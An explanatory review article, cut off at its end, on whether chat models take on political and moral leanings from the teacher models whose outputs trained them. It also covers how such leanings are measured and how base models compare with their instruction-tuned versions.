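# Do language models take on the political and moral leanings of the chat models that train them?

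## Teachers, students and the rival explanations of a shared leaning

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and hold a conversation. People ask them about practical tasks and about political and moral issues such as abortion and immigration. Researchers have repeatedly found that models from rival companies give similar answers on these issues, and that most lean somewhat left of centre.

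Developers also trained many of these models on answers that an older chat model wrote. The newer models' political leanings may have come from those answers, but at least three other things could produce the same resemblance, and much of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

Here, a stance is the position an answer takes on one issue, which can be support, opposition or neutrality. A leaning is a consistent pattern of stances across issues. Both words describe behaviour, so a model that regularly favours higher taxes on the rich and looser immigration rules has a left leaning, whether or not it makes sense to say it has beliefs.

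### Making a chat model

Developers start with pretraining. They collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the program's internal numbers until it is good at guessing how a passage continues. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to talk to because it only continues documents. If a user asks whether taxes should go up, it may reply with more survey questions, since survey questions on the web often follow one another.

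The classic description of the later stages of training is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which reports how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, gave them written instructions, and had them write good answers to the kinds of requests users send. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, on about 13,000 prompts. SFT maximizes log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the example answer y after the prompt x. The model imitates everything in the example, including its tone, its length and, if the prompt touches on politics, its slant.

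The next stage, preference optimization, uses judgments of which answer is better instead of example answers. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score r. The probability that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The chat model then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjusted the chat model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular shortcut, DPO (direct preference optimization), which drops the separate reward model and directly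 raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

A model that has gone through this further training is called instruction-tuned. Someone has to supply the answers and judgments for it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

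### Training on another model's answers

Few university groups could pay for all that. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, found a cheaper way at Stanford. They showed text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, 175 example instructions and answers that people had written, and had it write similar instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then used SFT to train LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on those examples, which took three hours and would have cost under $100 on most rented computers. When the five student authors compared the resulting model's answers blind with those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

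Researchers call text-davinci-003 the teacher and Alpaca the student. Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs or, if the developer has access to them, on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next piece of text. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited building competing models this way, which is one reason Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research.

They also noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, because those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, were shorter too. If a model can pick up brevity that nobody asked for, it might pick up a leaning the same way, and text-davinci-003 had one. *Personality testing of large language models* cites a comparison by Santurkar and colleagues of models' opinions with those of American social groups. It found that the liberal lean was especially pronounced in models tuned on human feedback,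 most notably text-davinci-003.

According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, using PPO and a reward model trained on human graders' comparisons. The graders' preferences therefore shaped the teacher, and the teacher's answers shaped Alpaca. So a student model can end up with the norms of annotators who never saw its output.

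Training on other models' answers has since become ordinary practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model whose developers took answers to chat and safety prompts from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and many of those on mathematics and code from QwQ-32B, another Chinese model. For preference optimization of the version that reasons before it answers, the developers used no human judges. They took the "preferred" answer from a large Qwen 3 model and the "rejected" one from a very small Qwen 3 model. They also filtered out examples whose reasoning featured "Chinese political values" too heavily, so they evidently thought a model could pick up political values from such data.

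Other companies disclose much less. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays reports from October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are only allegations, but they mean that outsiders often have to guess which model taught which.

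### The puzzle, and four ways to solve it

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, Alibaba and others, and nearly every test put most of them left of centre. Rozado rightly found the similarity across so many separate organizations noteworthy, since one would expect models from competitors in different countries to differ more.

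The pattern has lasted, with exceptions. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), *PoliticsBench* (2026) places seven of eight models between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, which was not a statistically significant lean. Models with similar positions on the American left–right scale can also differ on other issues. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine models and 24 issues, DeepSeek consistently backed the Chinese government where the others mostly took the opposite side.

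Rozado suggested two explanations for the shared leaning. ChatGPT, the first chat model to become widely popular, may have supplied training data for many of the others, so that its preferences "percolated" through to them. Or the leaning may be an unintended by-product of the instructions that companies give their annotators, or of the dominant cultural norms around them. He doubted the first explanation because he thought it would be surprising if every model he tested had been trained on ChatGPT's text, or if that text had enough influence to determine the politics of them all.

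Widespread borrowing is easier to believe in now than it was in 2024, although the recent disclosures and accusations concern newer models than the ones Rozado tested. Whether the borrowed text carries enough weight to affect a model's politics is harder to judge. In the same paper, he moved a version of GPT-3.5 to the right with about 32,000 snippets of text, so the quantity need not be vast. But he chose those snippets for their politics, and the text that a developer takes from a chat model is mostly about other things. Only experiments can settle whether a modest amount of mainly unpolitical text can set a model's political leaning.

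If teachers cause the shared leaning, a student's leaning should depend on which model's answers it learned from. Students of a conservative teacher should be conservative, and a model trained without chat-model text should lack the common leaning unless something else produces it. If a teacher has one stance that doesn't fit the rest of its politics, its students should also tend to have it. Independent developers would be unlikely to produce the same mismatch by chance.

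The shared-guidelines explanation holds that different developers gave their annotators similar instructions and so got similar models. If so, the leaning should exist in models tuned entirely on human answers and judgments, appear during tuning, and shift when a developer rewrites the instructions. Grok's position would fit this explanation if its developer had instructed annotators differently. But different teachers or different text could explain it equally well, so this one exception does not favor any of the explanations.

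A third possibility is shared pretraining text. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) traces the uniform left lean of the models it covers to a common "informational well". The developers need not have used the same documents, since *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports very similar stances on eight policy issues across different pretraining datasets. It also reports a strong correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models. If pretraining text explains the leaning, changing the corpus, or perhaps the language of the question, should change the models' stances. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that switching language was the most effective way to shift stances, and treats this as a sign that pretraining is responsible for some of them. This is weak evidence, because tuning data also differ between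 languages.

If the leaning came from pretraining, one would also expect base models to have it already. Rozado found his base models close to the centre, but they answered so incoherently that he would not draw conclusions from the result. He also allowed that a leaning could lie dormant after pretraining and appear only when politically neutral tuning taught the model to answer questions. This version of the pretraining account is hard to refute, because a centrist score from a base model does not count against it. It would count against this version if students with the same base model had leanings that followed those of their tuning data.

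Finally, the shared leaning could be partly a product of the tests, most of which force a choice from a fixed list. If so, it should shrink or break up when researchers reword the questions, reorder the options or let the models answer at length, and different tests should disagree. One of Rozado's tests, the Nolan Test, did disagree with the others, classing most of the same models as centrists. Rozado replied to sceptics that scores barely changed when he repeated the tests with different wording around each question. This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that the tests aren't skewed, since a skewed test would also give steady results.

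More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Alpaca's case combines two, since a preference came from human graders and reached Alpaca through its teacher. Web pages collected since 2022 include text that ChatGPT wrote, so a teacher can also influence a student through pretraining. The usual evidence, that a student resembles its teacher, is poorly suited to showing how much each explanation contributes to a shared leaning.

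### Convergence and transfer

Convergence means that a student model ends up closer to its teacher's leaning than its base model was. In an invented example, leanings are scored from 0 (always right-leaning) to 1 (always left-leaning). A base model scores 0.50, and its developer tunes it on the answers of a teacher that scores 0.80. The resulting student scores 0.75, so it has covered 0.25 of the 0.30 gap between the base model and the teacher.

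Now suppose that someone tunes the same base model on answers that people wrote, with no chat model involved, and it scores 0.74. The convergence would then be much weaker evidence that the student got its leaning from the teacher, because something else can move this base model nearly all the way to the teacher's score. That could be the instructions given to the annotators, or a leaning already present in the base model that any tuning would bring out.

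The teacher may have contributed more than the remaining 0.01, because the human answers could have moved one model to 0.74 while the teacher's answers independently moved the other to 0.75. Transfer means that the student's leaning changes because the teacher's does, with everything else held fixed. One way to test for it is to replace the teacher with one that scores 0.20 and change nothing else. If the student then scores 0.30, its leaning depends on the teacher's, but if it scores 0.74 again, the teacher's leaning made almost no difference.

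A two-teacher comparison trains the same student model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from a teacher of one leaning and once with answers from a teacher of the opposite leaning. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made their opposed teachers from one base model, Llama-3.1-8B. For political party, one teacher sided more often with the majority of Democrats in opinion surveys and the other with the majority of Republicans. Both then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary collections, covering common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school arithmetic. Training a student on these answers is task-only distillation, because none of the questions call for an opinion.

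Liu and colleagues score a student by counting the survey questions on which it gives group 1's majority answer (n₁) and those on which it gives group 2's (n₂). The score is n₁ / (n₁ + n₂), so 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. They measure transfer by taking the score of the student whose teacher favoured group 1 and subtracting the score of the student whose teacher favoured group 2. This largely cancels out the effects of what the two students share, such as pretraining text, questions and test.

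The comparison depends on the teachers being otherwise alike. If one were worse at arithmetic, its student might differ for that reason alone. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) guarded against this when they studied a moral disposition, the readiness to accept a risk of human harm in pursuit of a goal. They trained one copy of a model to accept such risks and another to avoid them, and used an unaltered copy as a third teacher. They kept only the science and reasoning questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained the students only on correct answers. The unaltered teacher helps show whether both altered teachers change their students' readiness to accept such risks from what it would otherwise have been, or only one does.

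Researchers have to build such teachers on purpose, and can make them more one-sided than any popular chat model. A gap between the students therefore proves that a leaning can pass from teacher to student, but it doesn't measure how much of ChatGPT's leaning passed to the models that learned from it. It also doesn't rule out the rival causes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base model scores 0.50, the left-leaning teacher 0.80 and the right-leaning teacher 0.20, and that their students finish at 0.75 and 0.65. The 0.10 gap between the students is due to transfer. But the right-leaning teacher's student has moved left by 0.15, away from its teacher, so something else must have moved it.

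## How political and moral leanings are measured

To show that a student model has moved towards its teacher's leanings, researchers must score both models. Most use questionnaires designed for people. The choice of questionnaire, its wording and how researchers handle refusals all affect the scores, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

### Political quizzes

The most popular instrument is the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Their answers produce an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). The 24 chat models Rozado tested averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social scale, which put them on the libertarian left.

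The quiz's owners do not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it from the website's results for 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Because there are so few economic items, switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of them moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social score for a social item. A few unstable answers about economics can therefore shift a model's economic score noticeably. Debevc and colleagues also warn that the quiz has hardly changed since 2001 and that its zero point may not match average opinion in any country today.

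Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, go further and deny that the Political Compass is a scientific instrument. Its makers have published little about how they developed or tested its propositions, which include one about astrology. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites Rozado's finding that different tests mostly agree on the direction of the lean. That agreement is less reassuring because the other tests have weaknesses too. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, note that one of them, the Political Coordinates Test, comes from a website that also has a quiz matching users to one of seven Greek gods.

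### Comparing models with real voters

Opinion polls offer better questions, and they come with human answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research had put to Americans. The researchers compare a model's answers with those of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. One question about guns has four answers running from "A great deal" to "Not at all", plus the option of refusing. The researchers read the probability the model gives to each answer's letter, rather than having it write a reply. They then rescale the four probabilities to add up to 1 and record refusal separately.

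The score is based on the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and the group's answers, which is the average number of steps along the list of answers that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing this distance by the largest possible number of steps and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal" to a question with four possible answers, a model that always picks the next answer on the list gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and one that always picks "Not at all", the last answer, gets 0. Across all the questions, text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, averaged 0.72 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives.

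This score depends on how widely a model spreads its probability over the answers, as well as on its leaning. For example, a group might split 40/30/20/10 over the four answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly, perhaps because it has not understood the question, scores 0.83 with that group, while one that always picks the group's most popular answer scores only 0.67. Comparing one model's scores with different groups is therefore safer than comparing different models' scores with one group.

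Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put models and voters on the same scale. They use 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), which surveyed 60,000 American voters in 2022. The questions cover topics such as gun control, abortion and policing, and a typical one is whether the government should ban assault rifles. They tell the model to pretend to be a voter and reply with a single word, usually "Support" or "Oppose". They then use principal components analysis, a statistical method, to find the one scale that best captures which answers tend to go together. Strong Democrats average about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. All the models they placed fell on the Democratic side.

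A score on this scale is easier to interpret than a quiz score, because it can be compared with those of actual voters. But the scale captures only 32% of the variation in people's answers, and a model's apparent leaning also depends on the role it is given. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models as a voter, but among the most conservative when the same researchers had models vote on bills as members of Congress. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe their results as positions that a model takes in a role. A comparison of teacher and student should at least give both the same role.

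### Classifying free-form answers

People who use chat models rarely send them survey questions. Faulborn and colleagues therefore had 11 models respond to 89 political statements, mostly in their own words, and trained a classifier to label each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They also used a reworded and a reversed version of every statement. One original statement praises a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections", and its reversal praises a leader who is accountable to both. They do not count a model as biased if it agrees with both versions.

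For each political side's statements, they subtract the number of disagreeing answers from the number of agreeing ones and divide by the number of all answers except the unrelated ones. They then subtract the left-wing figure from the right-wing figure and halve the result, which gives a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, agrees with 20% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, and is neutral on the rest. The left-wing figure is 0.4 and the right-wing figure is −0.4, so the score is (−0.4 − 0.4)/2 = −0.4.

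The main difficulty is labelling the answers. Two people who labelled the same 264 answers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The classifier matched their labels well only after the researchers excluded the answers it had classified with low confidence, which removed a third of the data. Many of those answers were probably hedged or ambiguous, so the results may overstate how often the models take a clear position.

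To get closer to ordinary use, Aldahoul and colleagues took the opening questions from 1,019 political conversations that Americans had had with ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three chat models then judged whether each answer was conservative, liberal or neutral. All five models leaned liberal on balance, as did the original ChatGPT answers. However, the judges' average kappa was only 0.38. The judges also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, whose models had written some of the answers. If the judges lean left themselves, they may label mildly liberal answers neutral, and the reported lean would then be too small.

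### Moral dilemmas and moral foundations

Moral tests follow similar formats. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses three such tests. MoralChoice describes a situation and offers two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The score is the probability the model gives each action, averaged over both orders of the options. In Norm Bank, the model labels an everyday action good, acceptable or wrong. The third test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Other tests, such as ManagerBench, set a practical goal against the risk of harming someone.

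The Moral Foundations Questionnaire works more like a political quiz. Among other things, it asks people to rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally are to their moral judgments. Averaging the ratings gives a score for each of five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Shaw and colleagues use a classifier to find the same five foundations in the reasons that models give for their verdicts on the Reddit posts, rather than giving the models the questionnaire.

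### Do forced choices and wording decide the result?

Röttger and colleagues doubt that multiple-choice tests reveal much about a model's values. Of the 12 earlier Political Compass studies they reviewed, ten had used prompts that pressed the model to choose an answer. When they gave ten models the same options without pressing them to choose, four never made a valid choice, and none did so more than 76% of the time. They argue that if a model doesn't choose an answer by default, the answer it gives when pressed is weak evidence of its values.

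The kind of pressure also affected whether models answered. The Llama 2 models had complied with plain instructions, but they stopped answering when the researchers added that the user would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, if the model did not pick an option. The GPT-4 models rarely complied with any of the instructions.

Rewording the question changed the models' scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" each proposition, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. Over ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Both models nevertheless stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings. Their answers changed again when they could reply freely.

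Rozado's steady scores seem to contradict this. He measured their spread over the ten runs of each test with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. The median was 8%, which for a model that averages −4 on the Political Compass would mean a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points.

Rozado picked the words around every question at random, from 18 openings and 28 endings. Each test therefore contained a similar mixture of wordings, whose effects largely averaged out. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for a whole test and then switched to another, which let each wording's effect build up over 62 questions. The two results can both be right, because Rozado showed that an average over many wordings is repeatable, while Röttger and colleagues showed that a score from a single wording can be far from that average. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis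 for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues also find that phrasing significantly affects the scores, while the usual technical settings for generating text hardly do.

Rozado's procedure also hides how often models decline to answer. If a model gave no usable answer, he repeated the question up to ten times, so a model that declined nine times and then agreed with a statement would count as agreeing.

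Aldahoul and colleagues checked their CES results by changing the prompt and comparing each model's answers with its original ones. For the 33 models that answered at least half the questions under every version, the average kappa was between 0.7 and 0.8 when they reworded the instruction, and about 0.7 when they stopped telling the model to pretend to be a voter. If support and opposition were equally common, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that 15% of the answers had changed, or about 14 of the 92 questions, so their conclusion that the positions are "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb is too generous. Consistency also varied greatly between models. Across the rewordings, GPT-4o averaged 0.96 and Llama 3.2 1B only 0.47.

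Debevc and colleagues ran the most thorough check, testing eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order. The larger models still came out on the libertarian left on average. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's individual answers pointed that way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting models write out an answer before choosing an option did not remove the lean, and in a small set of matched prompts the scores moved further left, especially when the model reasoned first. So the forced choice does not seem to create the left lean, at least in these models.

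In comparisons of teacher and student models, the direction of a lean is therefore fairly trustworthy, but its size is much less so. Rewording alone moved GPT-3.5's economic score by 1.7 points, so a student ending up one point closer to its teacher is very weak evidence that it took on the teacher's lean, unless both were tested with the same set of wordings.

Moral judgments may be even easier to disturb. Shaw and colleagues put a short, irrelevant story before each dilemma, such as one about a foul smell. In MoralChoice's clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action by 30 percentage points. Much of that drop came from adding any story at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did in these cases. The unpleasantness itself mattered more on Norm Bank, where it raised Gemma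 3 4B's probability of calling an action wrong by 53 points compared with a neutral story.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effects. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, by far the strongest model tested, so these figures should not be read as typical of leading chat models. They are more worrying for distillation experiments, which often use small student models.

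### False centrists

A model that is not responding to the questions at all can still score near the middle. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks the first option on the Political Compass would score 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale if "strongly disagree" is listed first, which would make it look decidedly authoritarian. If the options are reversed, the same model always answers "strongly agree", and its social score moves just as far in the other direction. Averaging the two scores gives zero, so the model wrongly appears centrist instead of authoritarian.

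Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral Nemo answered every CES question with whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose". Averaging over the two orders would have made it look perfectly balanced on every issue. They rightly excluded it and kept three other base models whose usual answers mostly stayed the same when the order changed.

The same problem affects some tuned models, and it can make them look extreme as well as centrist, so both kinds of result need the same check. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options for congressional votes, Llama 3.2 1B's answers agreed with each other slightly less than expected by chance. Their analysis of Congress still lists the model among the most liberal.

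Debevc and colleagues looked at individual answers and found another model that scored as a centrist but did not answer like one. Gemma 3 1B scored close to zero, yet it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" almost 80% of the time. Half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left and half away from it, the split expected by chance.

A model that agrees with whatever it reads will choose "agree" wherever it appears in the list, so changing the order of the answers does not reveal this tendency. Reversing the statements, as Faulborn and colleagues did, does reveal it. According to the review by Röttger and colleagues, an earlier study found that GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist on a negated version of the Political Compass, so some of its original score may have come from a tendency to agree.

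The case against Rozado's base-model results is less clear-cut but still serious. On average, 42% of the base models' answers were invalid, against 11% for the chat models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each answer to an option, then checked a sample by hand. He and GPT-3.5 agreed on 93% of the chat models' answers (a kappa of 0.91) but only 56% of the base models' (0.41). Random errors of this sort pull a score towards the middle, because random answers on the Political Compass average out at about zero. A base model with a real left lean could therefore score as a centrist. OpinionQA avoids having to classify written answers by reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly, but it then yields an opinion even for a model that would have written something unrelated.

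Other models answer the questions and still score in the middle without being moderate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias* asked whether a perfectly central score comes from consistent centrism or from diverse views that average out. Aldahoul and colleagues found that diverse views can produce such a score. Mistral Large's answers were liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Researchers also need results for each issue, because an overall score hides this kind of mismatch, which could help them trace a student model to its teacher.

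### Neutral answers and refusals

A neutral answer doesn't count on the Political Compass, so researchers who use it have often called such replies "invalid". Röttger and colleagues read 100 of them. In 95 the model emphasized that it could not express an opinion, but only six were outright refusals. In 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side despite the usual disclaimers, which may well reveal a leaning.

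Leaving such replies out can produce misleading results. When Aldahoul and colleagues stopped telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to pretend to be a voter, it answered only two of the 92 questions, or about 2%. Those two answers matched its earlier ones, giving a kappa of 1, even though the model's behaviour had changed almost completely. When the researchers counted refusals and other non-answers as a third category alongside support and opposition, the kappa fell to 0.01.

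Subtracting the share of conservative answers from the share of liberal ones also hides how often a model leans in either direction. In the test with real users' questions, Grok 4.1 Fast had a net liberal lean of 7 percentage points and the original ChatGPT answers had one of 6, but the judges called 81% of the ChatGPT answers neutral and only 66% of Grok's. Grok gave more liberal answers than ChatGPT and about twice as many conservative ones.

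A student model may learn from its teacher when to avoid taking a side, as well as which side to take. If the teacher declines most political questions and the student comes to do the same, that change matters to the student's users. The score that Liu and colleagues use, n₁ / (n₁ + n₂), could miss the change entirely because it leaves out every answer that matches neither group's majority. It could even show the student moving away from its teacher if the few questions the student still answers are unusual. Reporting the shares of support, opposition, neutrality and refusal separately avoids these problems.

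## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

If chat models get their leanings from a teacher model or from annotators during tuning, their base models should have those leanings only weakly or not at all. Several research groups have checked this by asking a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same questions. Because the two versions share their pretraining text, any difference between their answers must come from tuning or from using the test on a model that was not trained to answer questions.

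Tuning might add a leaning that the base model lacked. It might reveal one that the base model had but didn't express, because it continued the question as a document instead of answering it. Or it might make inconsistent stances consistent. A base model may write like a progressive campaigner after one prompt and a conservative columnist after the next, then answer everything in one voice after tuning. All three changes would look like the same leftward shift on a political test, so the base models' answers need to be examined in more detail than a single score provides.

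### The shift to the left

Rozado gave five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families the same 11 tests as the 24 chat models he tested, which had landed on the libertarian left of the Political Compass. He also compared the base models' scores with those produced by randomly chosen answers. The two were mostly indistinguishable, and the base models' incoherent replies made the result inconclusive. The study was also not a strict before-and-after comparison, because he did not test the base models behind many of the chat models, such as Claude and Gemini.

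Faulborn and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions in the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families. On their scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the base models all scored around zero, and the tuned versions were further left in all three families. This held for the Political Compass, for statements from the World Values Survey (a long-running academic survey), and across ten ways of asking. GPT-4, which they could test only in its tuned form, scored fairly close to the centre, so tuning does not have to produce a left-leaning model.

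Aldahoul and colleagues measured how far tuning moved three models by putting the CES questions to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3 (from Abu Dhabi), Llama 3.1 70B (from the United States) and Qwen 2.5 7B (from China). They ran each version five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first, and kept its most common answer to each question. On the 2022 questions, tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. On the 2024 questions, it moved Qwen 3.0 points, Falcon 2.4 and Llama 1.6. For comparison, the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican are about seven points apart on the 2022 scale.

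The tuned models also ended up close together. On the 2022 questions, all three scored near −2.75, slightly to the right of the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. Tuning had shifted them by very different amounts, so their base versions must have been spread over roughly 2.4 points. Several other chat models in the study, including GPT-4o, score well to the left of strong Democrats, so the three models had not just reached the end of the scale. On the 2024 questions, the tuned scores were more spread out, between −1.84 and −2.66.

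Learning from the same teacher model would explain why three developers' models have nearly the same leanings, but the developers giving their annotators similar instructions would explain it equally well. With only three models, some of the similarity could also be chance.

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics while Biden was still the Democratic candidate for US president. Neutral questions asked what the policies were, and others asked about their benefits or harms. A program then scored the replies by looking up positive and negative words in a dictionary. For all three kinds of question, the average score gap in Biden's favour across three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models was larger after tuning. It grew from 0.127 to 0.184 for neutral questions, from 0.070 to 0.159 for questions about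 benefits, and from 0.012 to 0.117 for questions about harms.

The base models already favoured Biden before tuning. The gap in his favour was 69% as large as in the tuned models on neutral questions, but only 10% as large on questions about harm. Some of the neutral gap may come from the subject matter, since a plain description of mass deportation contains more negative words than a plain description of cheaper medicines. Subject matter explains the growth after tuning less well, because the questions stayed the same.

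Potter and colleagues also had each model vote between Biden and Trump 100 times. All three tuned versions chose Biden every time. Of the base models, Qwen1.5 72B did the same, Llama 3 70B chose him 85 times, and Mixtral chose him 47 times, about what chance would produce. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when Trump's name came first in the prompt, so they may reflect the order of the names more than a preference.

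### What the base models started from

Four research groups using different tests found that tuned models lean further left than base models, so the shift is well supported. It is much less certain whether the base models were neutral to begin with.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports the probability that models gave to "yes" on 1,222 political yes-or-no questions. The base version of Llama 70B averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 percentage points, so it was close to undecided on almost every question. The tuned version averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 41 points, because it gave a firm yes to some questions and a firm no to others. Counting only the likelier answer hides this difference, because it turns the base model's slight leanings into 860 yeses and 362 noes, which looks like a set of opinions. The base version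 of another model, OLMo, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and its tuned version still did so on 1,156 of them.

Aldahoul and colleagues also counted only the most common answer. Their base models usually gave the same answer when the order of the options changed, so they were not just picking whichever came first. But that check would not detect a mild tendency to answer "Support", which would move a model's score towards the centre because support for conservative proposals cancels out support for liberal ones. Not all of the base models were near the centre, either. Llama 3.1 70B scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions before any tuning, which is between the scores of weak and strong Democrats and well over half of the way from zero to its final score. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the partisan pattern is "not principally a function of pretraining data", but on the 2022 questions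 that conclusion fits Falcon and Qwen much better than Llama.

Wording had an even larger effect on the base models that Faulborn and colleagues tested. When they asked the base version of Llama 2 7B for its opinion on each statement, its answers were moderately left-leaning. When they asked it to "please respond" to the statement, its answers were far to the right, while the tuned version's still leaned left. A researcher who used only the second wording would report that tuning had moved the model from far right to left, a much larger change than one who used only the first would find. The base model's average across all the wordings is near zero, but it combines contradictory results.

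Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gives examples of such contradictions. She gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." as if it were that conservative think tank, and "The ACLU fights for..." as if it were that civil liberties group, using "we" for both. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", and it wrote that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people". The political viewpoint the base model writes from seems to depend on the opening words. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* also reports that base models already contain stances, so most of them are probably not neutral.

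Tuning may organise leanings that the base model already has, and a measurement by Aldahoul and colleagues supports this idea. They code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculate the variance of each model's answers. They treat low variance as a sign of a coherent ideology. The base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, whose variance is 0.79, while the tuned versions fell to about the level of strong partisans, who average 0.61.

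However, the variance of answers coded this way is 1 − m², where m is the average answer, so it depends only on how lopsided the answers are. A variance of 0.79 means that about 73% of them fall on one side, and 0.61 means about 81%. Any model that moves from an even mix to mostly liberal answers will therefore appear more coherent, so this result largely measures the leftward shift a second time. Better evidence of coherence would be a tuned model that keeps the same stance when the wording changes.

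### More neutral answers after tuning

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked models whether they supported the position in a post, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure. They worded the question in five ways. For three model families, they compared the base model with the tuned one and measured how well the answers to the five wordings agreed.

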